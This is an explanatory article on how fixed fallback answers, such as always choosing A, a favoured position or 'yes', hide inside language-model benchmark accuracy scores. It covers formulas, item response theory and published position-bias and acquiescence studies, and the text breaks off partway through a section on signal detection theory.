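# Detecting fixed answer strategies behind language model benchmark scores

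## How a fixed answer strategy hides in an accuracy score

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question comes with a short list of possible answers, and the model has to pick one, usually by giving its letter. The model's accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Developers publish this figure when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by it.

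A model can get part of its accuracy score without using the question. If it answers C whenever it cannot work out the answer, it will be right on those questions where C is correct. Students guess too, and educational testing has a long literature on detecting guessing from their answers. Much of that literature applies to language models, with changes.

A question together with its options is an *item*, and the list of options that count as correct is the *answer key*. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reproduces an item from a school science test about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. Heat is correct, so the item's *key position* is A. Ok and colleagues rotated the options, moving heat to B, C and D in turn. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four orders. Anyone who had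 seen only the original order would have concluded that the model knew the answer.

The results of many models on one benchmark form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break an evaluation into three choices: which items to ask, how to score each, and how to combine the scores. Accuracy, the simplest set of choices, uses every item, scores each 0 or 1, and averages each model's row. The resulting score doesn't show which options the model chose or which items it got right. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, object to accuracy because reducing every response to right or wrong hides systematic patterns of error.

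### Three kinds of fallback

A *fallback strategy* is a rule for choosing an answer without using the question's content. A model may follow it on every item or only some.

The simplest fixed strategy is to give the same answer to every question. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed a small pretrained model until each weight in its main layers could take only three values. The resulting model, Cloe, scored 22.97% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. This is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Cloe had answered A on 13,852 of the 14,042 questions (98.6%), so its score was close to the share of questions whose correct answer is A. Without the answer counts, the obvious reading of the score was that compression had wiped out what the model knew.

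A model can also fall back on one answer only when it cannot solve an item. This is harder to spot because the habitual answers are mixed with genuine ones. *PageRecall* (2026), which tests question answering from scientific papers, describes a system with an unremarkable accuracy of 84% over 50 questions. It answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Only 8 answers were wrong, so at least 14 of the 22 Ds were correct, and the system chose D at most 8 more times than the answer key did. Fei and colleagues include this behaviour in a statistical model, where the fallback has more weight on items that are harder relative to the language model's ability. They separate it from a position preference that is present on easy and hard items alike.

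The remaining case is a skewed mixture, in which the model spreads its answers unevenly over the options. Uniform guessing, where each option is equally likely, is the limiting case. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 four-option questions on water chemistry that call for a simulator. Without the simulator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose B 109 times and A only 20 times, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose C 101 times. The favoured letter differs from model to model, so an evaluator cannot look for one particular letter. On *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, some weak models favour A, while others favour B, C or D.

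### The mixture formula

One formula covers all three cases. Suppose a model solves a share s of the items. On the rest it ignores the content and picks position j with probability r_j, where the r_j add up to one. Let q_j be the share of those unsolved items whose key stands at position j. An unsolved item with its key at j comes out right with probability r_j, and such items make up a share (1 − s) q_j of the whole benchmark. Adding the solved items to the lucky hits at every position gives, for K options,

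accuracy = s + (1 − s) × (r_1 q_1 + r_2 q_2 + … + r_K q_K).

A model that always gives the same answer has s = 0 and a single r_j equal to 1. If it gives that answer only when it can't solve a question, the r_j values are the same, but s is above zero.

Now let the key be *balanced* over the unsolved items, so that each position is correct equally often. Every q_j is then 1/K. That factor comes out of the sum, what remains inside is the sum of the r_j, and the r_j add up to one. So

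accuracy = s + (1 − s)/K.

The r_j drop out, so on a balanced key every fallback strategy scores the same as guessing each option equally often.

If a model solves 20% of the items on a four-option benchmark (s = 0.20) and answers C on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, assuming C is correct on a quarter of the unsolved items. A model that solves the same share and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest has the same expected accuracy.

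Some published results come close to testing this directly. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) ran Jais, an Arabic-extended model, on 4,927 Arabic medical questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the option letters. Jais often put its probability on the Arabic spelling of an option letter. It chose C on 59.6% of the questions when Mariya counted both spellings, but on 28.5% when she counted only Latin letters. Changing the count changed the chosen option on 1,746 questions, more than a third of the set. Accuracy was 30.8% under one count and 29.7% under the other, a difference Mariya could not distinguish from zero. In a second example, the model Cloe's share of A answers fell from 98.6% to 48% after further training, and its MMLU accuracy went from 22.97% to 24.31%.

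In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) took 899 questions from Chilean teacher examinations and moved the correct answer to A, B, C and D in turn. Some models scored lower when it was at D. But with the original answer key, in which correct answers were spread approximately evenly across the four positions, the ordinary score was very close to the average of the four placements, so the weakness at D did not show in it.

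### Balanced and unbalanced keys

If the correct answers are unevenly distributed across the options, the strategies have different expected scores. With s still at 0.20, suppose the correct answer is C for 35% of the unsolved items. A model that falls back on C then has an expected accuracy of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.48, or 48%. If the other 65% are split evenly over A, B and D, a model that falls back on A has an expected accuracy of 37.3%. A model that guesses evenly across the four options still has an expected accuracy of 40%.

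A rearrangement of the sum makes the condition plain:

r_1 q_1 + … + r_K q_K = 1/K + the sum over j of (r_j − 1/K)(q_j − 1/K).

The second term is zero if either the answer key or the model's fallback answers are spread evenly across the answer options. The fallback raises the model's score only when both are uneven and favor the same options, and it lowers the score when they favor opposite ones.

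Real answer keys can be uneven across positions. Mariya's English questions come from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions, and over a third of them have A as the correct answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports the key of UA-JudgeExam, a bank of 11,990 questions for Ukrainian judges. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) lists the share of each position in the key of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options.

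| Benchmark | Options | Key positions | Best constant answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (single-choice validation items) | 4 | A 33.7%, B 26.1%, C 21.9%, D 18.3% | 33.7% | Mariya |
| PHREEQC-MCQ-200 | 4 | A 31.5%, B 23.5%, C 24.0%, D 21.0% | 31.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| UA-JudgeExam | 4 | A 28.9%, B 24.8%, C 24.8%, D 21.5% | 28.9% | Ovcharov |
| MedAraBench (Arabic) | 4 to 6 | about 24% each for A to D | 24.0% | Mariya |
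| MMLU-Pro | 10 | between 8.2% and 11.3% each | 11.3% | *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* |

The MedMCQA figures matter most in practice. If the unsolved items follow the same distribution, a model with s = 0.20 that falls back on A would score 47.0%, while an equally skilled model that falls back on D would score 34.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe their key as approximately uniform, yet always answering A scores 31.5% on it, above the 27.0% that GPT-5.4 scored without the simulator.

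A fixed answer can score higher when there are only two options, since one label can easily be correct more than 60% of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Cloe gave the same answer to every question and scored 62.7%, exactly the share of the more common label. The uncompressed original also scored 62.7%, so a table of retained capability would have put Cloe at 100% on that task.

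Ovcharov uses the sum of r_j q_j as a correction. He showed models the four options with the question hidden, to see whether the options alone give the answer away. Habit accounts for nearly all of the 29.2% scored by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, even though that score is above chance and looks like a leak. The model answered A on 92% of the items, and A was the key on 29% of the items. Multiplying its answer share by the key share for each letter and adding the products gives 28.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0% in the same test against an expected 23.8%, so something in the options must have helped it.

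Two models with the same leaderboard score can differ in skill. The C strategy above scored 48% with 20% of the items solved, while a model that guesses evenly would need to solve 30.7% to match it. The positions of the correct answers can also change which of two models ranks higher. On a balanced answer key, a model that solves 20% of the items and answers C on the rest scores 40%, while one that solves 25% and guesses evenly on the rest scores 43.75%. If C is the correct answer to 35% of the unsolved items, the first model scores 48% and the second still scores 43.75%, so the weaker model ranks higher. Reordering the options to balance the key would put the stronger model ahead again.

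### Accuracy by key position

A simple split of the same data brings the habit into view. Take only the items whose key stands at position j. The model solves a share s of them and hits the others with probability r_j, so

accuracy at key position j = s + (1 − s) r_j.

With s = 0.20, the C strategy has an accuracy of 100% on items keyed C and 20% on items keyed A, B or D. The even guesser has an accuracy of 40% in all four groups. An evaluator who has kept the chosen letters and the answer key can compute these accuracies without running the model again.

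Because no r_j is negative, s cannot exceed the lowest of the K accuracies in the split. Their unweighted average is s + (1 − s)/K for any answer key, because each position now counts equally. If s is zero, the K accuracies add up to exactly one. Ovcharov uses that sum to test whether a model reads the options at all.

Without the simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 37.0% of the water-chemistry questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy was 68.8% on C-keyed items but 12.8% on B-keyed items. By the formula, it solved at most about 13% of the questions, though this upper limit is imprecise because there were only 47 B-keyed items. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 7.9% on A-keyed items to 51.1% on B-keyed items. Once Sonnet could use the simulator, its accuracy varied only from 83.0% to 88.1% across key positions. It may still have preferred C, because the gap between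 two positions is (1 − s) times the difference in their r_j, which shrinks when few items remain unsolved.

The formula rests on three assumptions that hold only roughly. First, the order of the options does not affect results on the solved items. Second, whether the model solves an item does not depend on the position of the correct answer. Otherwise, correct answers can be unevenly distributed across positions in the unsolved items even when they are balanced across the full benchmark. Third, the model's choice on an unsolved item does not depend on the item's content.

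The radiator item does not fit this last condition well. When "heat" was at B, Phi-3-mini gave it a probability of 0.44 and gave "electrical" at A 0.56. The model partly recognised the answer, but its preference for A decided the choice. Ovcharov found the same effect when he moved the correct answer of 400 items through all four positions, again with the question hidden. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first position 7.7% of the time and was right on 12.2% of the items with the correct answer there. It chose the last position 45.0% of the time and was right on 65.0%. Under the mixture formula, accuracy should exceed the choice rate by the same amount at every position, three quarters of s. The difference was 4.5 percentage points at the first position and 20 at the last. A position preference decides partly recognised items as well as unrecognised ones, and the formula does not account for this because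 it treats every item as either solved or unsolved.

Ok and colleagues have a version that does not need this division. They asked each question once per rotation of its options and sorted the items by whether the chosen content ever changed. Accuracy with the key at position j is then the share of items that are right under every rotation, plus the share that change times the measured accuracy of the changing items at j. This is true by arithmetic. It also accounts for a group that the mixture formula omits, the items on which a model chooses the same wrong option wherever it appears and so scores nothing. If a model solves 20% of the items, is firmly wrong on 30% and falls back on the other 50%, it scores 32.5% on a balanced four-option key. Solving s + (1 − s)/4 for s would give only 10%. The score is still the same for every fallback, but s cannot be calculated from accuracy alone.

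Across 41 models, on benchmarks with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that accuracy differed by 16.7 points on average between the best and worst positions for the correct answer. For 15.4% of model pairs, which model scored higher changed between rotations of the options. Dividing out each model's estimated letter preference cut the 16.7 points to 9.6 but left the reversals at 15.4%. Most of the reversals therefore probably have another source, such as near-ties between options, where any change of order can change the model's answer.

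### Ability, difficulty and the two-parameter curve

Accuracy treats all items alike. *Item response theory* (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, does not. It places respondents and items on a common scale. A respondent's position on the scale is its *ability*, written θ, and an item's position is its *difficulty*, written b. An item also has a *discrimination* a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The two-parameter curve, which Hofmann and colleagues fitted to the results of 102 language models, gives the chance of a correct answer as

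P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability θ at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0, a model of ability 1 answers it correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, and a model of ability −1 does so with probability 18%. If the discrimination were 0.5, those probabilities would be 62% and 38%, and the item would be much less useful for telling which model is better.

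For very weak models the curve falls toward zero, although a model guessing evenly among four options would get about 25% right. Adding a guessing parameter corrects this. The two-parameter curve is still enough to predict the pattern of right and wrong answers along a row of the table, and a fixed strategy breaks that pattern in a recognisable way. For example, a model of ability −1 that always answers C will get a C-keyed item of difficulty 2 right and a D-keyed item of difficulty −2 wrong. If both items have a = 1.5, the curve gives the model about a 1% chance of getting the first right and an 82% chance of getting the second right.

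## Preferences for answer positions and letters

A model that defaults to C may prefer the letter C or the third place in the list. An ordinary benchmark run can't distinguish the two, because C always labels the third option. A *position preference* is a tendency to choose the option in a particular place, whatever its label or content. A *label preference* is a tendency to choose the option with a particular symbol, such as the letter A, whatever its place or content. The system in *PageRecall* that answered D on 22 of 50 questions could have had either preference, since D was also the last option. The remedy in that paper was a majority vote over three orders of the options, which works against both preferences and so didn't identify the cause.

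### Telling letter from place

Suppose a model gives each option a score that is the sum of three parts: one for its content, one for its position and one for its letter. The model picks the option with the highest score. In the usual layout A always comes first, B second and so on, so an experimenter has to break that pairing to separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter.

| Change to the item | What moves relative to the content | Preference that can change the answer |
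|---|---|---|
| Reorder the contents, keep the letters running A to D | Letter and place | Either |
| Reorder the letters, keep the contents where they are | Letter | Label |
| Reorder the contents together with their letters | Place | Position |
| Remove the letters and reorder the contents | Place | Position |

Preferences for positions and for labels are easiest to tell apart in a task with no right answer. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to pick any one of four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and changed their order from request to request. A version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, regardless of its position. Grok 3, from xAI, picked the first option in all 50 replies, although RV was first in only 11 of them. Models can also avoid the first option. Across 711 combinations of model, task and label set, the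 first option's share of choices differed detectably from one quarter in 477, and it was below one quarter in 211 of those.

The evidence from real questions is less clear. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on MMLU and two other benchmarks. They first moved every correct answer to the same position. Llama-30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every one at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran ChatGPT, scored 67.2% with the original positions and 65.3% with every correct answer at A, so Llama-30B, the weaker model on the original test, outscored it on the version with every correct answer at A.

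Moving the correct answer changes both its letter and its place in the list. To separate the two effects, Zheng and colleagues tested models with the letters shuffled (B, D, A, C, for example) and with the letters removed, so that the model chose by content. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the possible letters of the correct answer, or across its places when there were no letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the usual layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Because shuffling breaks the link between letter and place, the 5.1 points suggest that the model preferred certain letters. Removing the letters lowered the standard deviation on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points across the 20 models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letters mattered more than places, and that the effects of place were irregular. Without letters, for instance,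 the standard deviation fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 points for Llama-30B and rose from 4.1 to 4.9 for Llama-2-70B.

Removing the letters also changed how Zheng and colleagues read answers from the open models. They had to compare the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of single letters. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and by 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions. Some of the drop in the measure may come from this change in method. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is better evidence, because that model still chose from the list and wrote out its choice.

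In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) kept the letters and found a different ranking of letter and order effects. They first reversed the letters while leaving the answer contents in place, then reversed the order of the contents with their letters attached. Each time, they counted the questions on which the model's answer changed. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, the strongest models they tested, reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 24.2% of its answers when the letters were reversed and 31.0% when the order was reversed. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

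These results can both be right because they use different measures. The standard deviation across letters rises only when changes repeatedly favour the same letters, while a count of changed answers includes every change. Ok and colleagues proved that, when each item is run with every rotation of its options, the standard deviation equals the share of items whose answer changes multiplied by how much accuracy on those items varies with the position of the correct answer. Changes amount to a fixed strategy only if they go in a consistent direction. A new order could change many answers in no consistent direction, while letters could change fewer answers but shift them the same way.

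A count of changed answers includes some that would have changed anyway. Satla and Nagaraj tested 41 model versions on 60 reasoning questions and repeated the identical prompt to measure and subtract these changes. In 18 versions run at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, new labels changed 6.7 more answers per hundred than a plain repeat, and a new order changed 8.2 more. In 10 further versions, the figures were 11.8 and 16.6. In 13 versions run without a temperature setting, both were below one. The uncertainty ranges for labels and order overlap in all three groups, so it is still unclear which matters more.

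In the same test, Satla and Nagaraj could compare 17 versions on how strongly the model preferred one meaningless label in an arbitrary-choice task and how many answers it changed on real questions. They found no clear association between the two. An evaluator who sees a model pick RV 47 times out of 48 therefore still doesn't know how it will behave on a hard chemistry question.

In very long lists, an option's position seems to affect models' choices more than its number does. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models 160 candidates at a time, and most models picked heavily from the front of the list. The tendency persisted when the numbering was reversed.

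### Moving the correct answer in recent models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving test on eight newer models, from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They asked every MMLU question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, for a total of 56,168 prompts per run. They measured the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies, here called the *spread*. The prompts asked for either an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning first, and included either no worked examples or five.

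For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, Li and colleagues used 25 questions from each of the 57 subjects, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples. The table gives the spread in percentage points, with English in the first four columns of figures.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
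|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
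| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly after five examples, lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. When the prompt asked it to reason first and gave no examples, its spread was 5.1 points. Reasoning reduced the English spread for most of the models. GPT-5.2 was an exception. Its English spread ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points and was largest when the prompt combined reasoning with examples. Its spread in Chinese reached 20.8 points, far higher than in the other languages, and that measurement should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

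Li and colleagues conclude that answer position affects larger models less. The trend is rough, since Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the spread of Qwen3-8B when answering directly without examples. They also tested *thinking models*, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and found almost the same accuracy at all four positions. They tested two DeepSeek models, but DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even across positions with thinking mode off, so the evidence that thinking reduces the effect comes mostly from DeepSeek-V3.2.

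Chance alone will produce some spread between the best and worst of four accuracies, so small spreads may be noise. At 80% accuracy on the 1,425 questions per language, the spread from chance would be about 2 points if the four runs were independent, and less when they share the same questions. DeepSeek-V4's 1.6-point spread in Spanish could therefore be noise. On the full English set, the spread from chance would be 0.7 points, so nearly all the English spreads are real.

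The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so A was always at the top. Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first, which could reflect a preference for the letter A, for the first position, or both. The design therefore measures the combined effect of the two preferences, although the title uses the term "position bias".

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, also has a strong position bias on questions about images.

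### A lower bound from the spread

The mixture formula turns a spread into a statement about fallback answers. With a share s of the items solved, accuracy at key position j is s + (1 − s) r_j, so subtracting the lowest accuracy from the highest leaves

spread = (1 − s) × (largest r_j − smallest r_j).

The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed one, so

1 − s ≥ spread.

Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly after five examples, must then have used a fallback on at least 56.9% of the questions. The true share is exactly 56.9% only if the fallback always selects the same position. If it selected A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% each, the gap between A and each other position would be 0.6, and the fallback share would be 56.9%/0.6, or about 95%.

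Using the lowest of the four accuracies as an upper limit on s gives a tighter bound, but it also counts firm mistakes as fallbacks. In a firm mistake, the model picks the same wrong option wherever that option is placed. These mistakes drop out of the subtraction that gives the spread, so the bound from the spread still holds for the fallback share when some unsolved items are firm mistakes.

Part of the bound does not depend on assumptions about how the model guesses. The difference between two accuracies cannot be larger than the share of questions answered correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. So on at least 56.9% of the questions, Qwen3-1.7B chose the correct answer when it was in position A and a different answer when the correct one was in position B.

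A model may use the content of an item even when the arrangement of the options decides its answer. For example, a model might narrow every hard item down to the correct answer and one wrong option, then choose whichever comes earlier. It would get all the hard items right when the correct answer is first and none when it is last. The spread in accuracy would equal the whole share of hard items, although the model used the content of every one.

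Real models do something like this. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) had a model judge each of 20 options on its own, then checked which options its answer moved between when the list was shuffled. The order mostly affected which of its few highest-ranked options the model chose. Ok and colleagues found that answers change mainly when the two leading options are close in probability. For a typical model and benchmark, when an item whose answer changed was compared with a stable one, the changed item had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The spread is therefore a lower bound on the share of items decided by letter or position, and for some of those items the correct answer was already among the model's highest-ranked options.

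The bound also fails if moving the options changes the question. "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of a list, so a model that misses such an item after a reshuffle may have no preference. Conversely, a spread near zero does not rule out fallback answers. A model that guesses evenly across the options has no spread, and a model that favours A on some subjects and D on others can have very little.

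The factor 1 − s also distorts comparisons between models. If one model averages 50% over the four placements and another averages 90%, and every unsolved item is a fallback, then 1 − s is 66.7% for the weaker model and 13.3% for the stronger. A 15-point spread in the weaker model and a 3-point spread in the stronger then correspond to the same gap of 0.225 between the most and least favoured positions. This may explain some of the improvement with size that Li and colleagues report. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which Tamba tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect a position bias only where base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there are too few wrong answers for a preference to show.

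### Four placements and one ordinary score

Lelièvre and colleagues tested models' teaching knowledge with the correct answer placed at A, B, C and D in turn. For each placement, they swapped the correct answer with the option already there and left the other two alone. The ordinary score almost matched the average across the four placements, so it did not show that some models did worse when the correct answer was at D. The researchers note that their test cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

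The match follows from the balanced key, which gives every r_j a weight of one quarter, as does the average over the four placements. Consider a model that solves 60% of the items and spreads its other answers evenly over A, B and C. It scores 73.3% when the correct answer is placed at A, B or C and 60% when it is placed at D, for an average of 70%. An ordinary run on a balanced key also gives 70%, because each position holds the correct answer for a quarter of the items.

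However, a close match does not prove that the key is balanced. If D were correct on only 18.3% of the unsolved items, as it is across MedMCQA's whole key, the same model would score 70.9%, and 899 questions are too few to distinguish that reliably from 70%. An evaluator has to look at the four placements separately.

### Where the preferences come from

A model may prefer a particular letter, regardless of where it appears in the list. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, tested this with a *null prompt*, which leaves out the question's content to show what a model answers by default. Every option read "choice". They averaged the results over all 24 orders of the letters to separate the effect of each letter from that of its position. All the models they tested favoured A.

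For three open models, GPT-2, Mistral and SOLAR, a letter's probability under the null prompt closely followed accuracy on the MMLU items whose correct answer was that letter, but this was not true for the Llama models. GPT-2 answered A almost every time and scored 23.1%, which is the average share of A in the subjects' answer keys. For some models, therefore, a letter preference measured without any question can predict which items the model will score well on.

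How often each letter is the right answer in training text may contribute to a model's preference for certain letters but cannot fully explain that preference. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

Worked examples in the prompt can also create or change a preference. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. In tests by Li and colleagues, five examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's spread on direct answers from 1.6 to 10.1 points and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 7.8 to 3.4. Li and colleagues suspect an uneven mix of correct letters in the examples, which came from an existing collection, but they did not vary that mix. A fallback on B found for one model with one prompt may not hold for another model or prompt.

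Models show similar preferences when they write questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions and recorded where each put the correct answer. Llama models often put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended toward B, and Gemini models toward B and C. Nearly all the models put it at D too rarely. When the prompt asked for options without letters, the correct answer moved toward the first place, so in this case the letters had been limiting a position preference.

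In one of the Llama models, Tang and colleagues also altered the internal activity near the end of the question, before the model had written any options. The most effective setting moved the correct answer from A to B in over 22% of cases. The correct answer's position was therefore already partly set at that point.

This matters for answer keys, because developers increasingly use models to write test questions. Unless someone shuffles the options, the key will contain too few Ds, and a model that avoids D will score higher as a result. The model in the example above, which solves 60% of the items and never falls back on D, would score 73.3% instead of 70% on a key with no Ds.

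## Preferences for yes or no

A model that can't solve yes-or-no questions can fall back on always saying yes or always saying no. Cloe, the compressed model, gave the same answer to every BoolQ question. Survey researchers have studied a similar habit in people for decades. They call it *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. A person who acquiesces may say yes to "Is the new tax fair?" and yes again to "Is the new tax unfair?" Either answer alone looks like an opinion, but the habit becomes clear from the two together. Most tests for it in language models also ask a question and its opposite.

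### Agreement or the word "no"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias with 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had five wordings. The neutral wording named both options, such as "valid" and "void". The other four asked whether the first option was true, whether the model agreed that it was (once as "do you agree" and once as "don't you agree"), and whether the model disagreed.

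A model that tends to agree should choose the first option more often when the question asserts it. In English, all five models chose it less often. When the question asked "do you disagree", a "no" supported the assertion, but four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models favor the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The models showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

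The table gives the English results as shares of all answers. The last column adds the share of "yes" answers to "do you agree" and the share of "yes" answers to "do you disagree".

| Model | Second option, neutral | "No", plain question | "No", do you agree | "No", do you disagree | Two "yes" shares added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 14.1% | 41.0% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 126.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.3% | 61.5% | 58.3% | 21.6% | 120.1% |
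| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% | 29.3% | 24.7% | 47.3% | 128.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 47.9% | 62.8% | 62.0% | 7.9% | 130.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 63.2% | 58.2% | 43.5% | 98.3% |

The problem with Braun's comparison for "do you disagree" is that the two shares measure opposite verdicts. The second option in the neutral wording rejects the assertion, while a "no" to "do you disagree" accepts it. It is fairer to compare the two wordings that ask opposite things. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of them for each assertion, so its two "yes" shares add up to 100%. A lean toward "no" would put the total below 100%. The total is 98% for GPT-4o but 120% or more for four of the models, so by this measure those four lean toward yes, as acquiescence predicts. A model that treated "disagree" as "agree" could also exceed 100%, but Llama-3.3 70B clearly did not do this, since it answered yes to 38% of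 one set and 92% of the other.

The neutral wording is also a poor baseline. On 1,246 contract clauses, half of which capped a party's liability, Llama-3.1 8B chose "Cap" over "Uncapped" 1,241 times under the neutral wording and scored 50%. The plain yes-or-no question raised its accuracy to 80%. Many of the extra "no" answers to that question corrected the habit of choosing "Cap" that the neutral wording had brought out.

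### The competence floor

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) presents a test on which giving the same answer every time gets no credit. Its 14,320 prompts cover simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, it follows that they might be there, but the reverse does not follow. Ten of the 13 inference patterns are valid.

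The researchers asked about each inference in both an affirmative form ("Is it true that...?") and a negated form ("Is it false that...?"). Negation reverses the correct answer, so the two forms and the two correct answers make a grid of four cells.

| | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | Yes | No |
| Invalid inference | No | Yes |

Averaging the accuracies in the two "yes" cells gives the accuracy on yes-keyed items, those whose correct answer is yes. The two "no" cells give the accuracy on no-keyed items. The *competence floor* is the lower of the two:

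floor = min(accuracy on yes-keyed items, accuracy on no-keyed items).

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, one that answers by coin toss has a floor of about 0.5, and a perfect one has a floor of 1. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, was right on 93.8% of the yes-keyed items and 9.5% of the no-keyed items, so its floor was 0.095, although its overall score of 54.8% could suggest slight skill. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The highest was 0.675, for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which scored 81.8% overall.

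These figures are for immediate answers. Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, set OpenAI's GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level, and read only the first word of each reply. DeepSeek-R1, a family trained to reason before answering, leaned heavily toward yes under these conditions, but this is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

The direction of the lean depends on both the question and the model. On the easy inference from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned toward yes. On a harder pattern, the fallacy of concluding that two events will probably both happen because each is probable, 13 models leaned toward yes and 16 toward no. Models seem to fall back on their own preference for yes or no when they can't work out the answer. In the Qwen3 family, larger models generally leaned less. The gap between the two accuracies fell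 from 84 points in the smallest model to 17 in the largest, although the 14-billion-parameter model leaned more than the 8-billion one.

Replies that are neither yes nor no also lower the floor, because they count as errors. Llama-3.1 8B gave such replies 14.3% of the time, and its floor was 0.469. If those replies were spread evenly across the items, its accuracy when it answered yes or no would be about 58% for yes-keyed items and 55% for no-keyed ones, both above chance.

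### Sensitivity and criterion

A model with a floor below 0.5 may still have skill. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures skill and leaning separately. It starts from the *hit rate*, H, which is the share of yes-keyed items that the respondent answers yes, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, which is the share of no-keyed items answered yes. If every reply is a yes or a no, H is the accuracy on yes-keyed items and 1 − F is the accuracy on no-keyed items.

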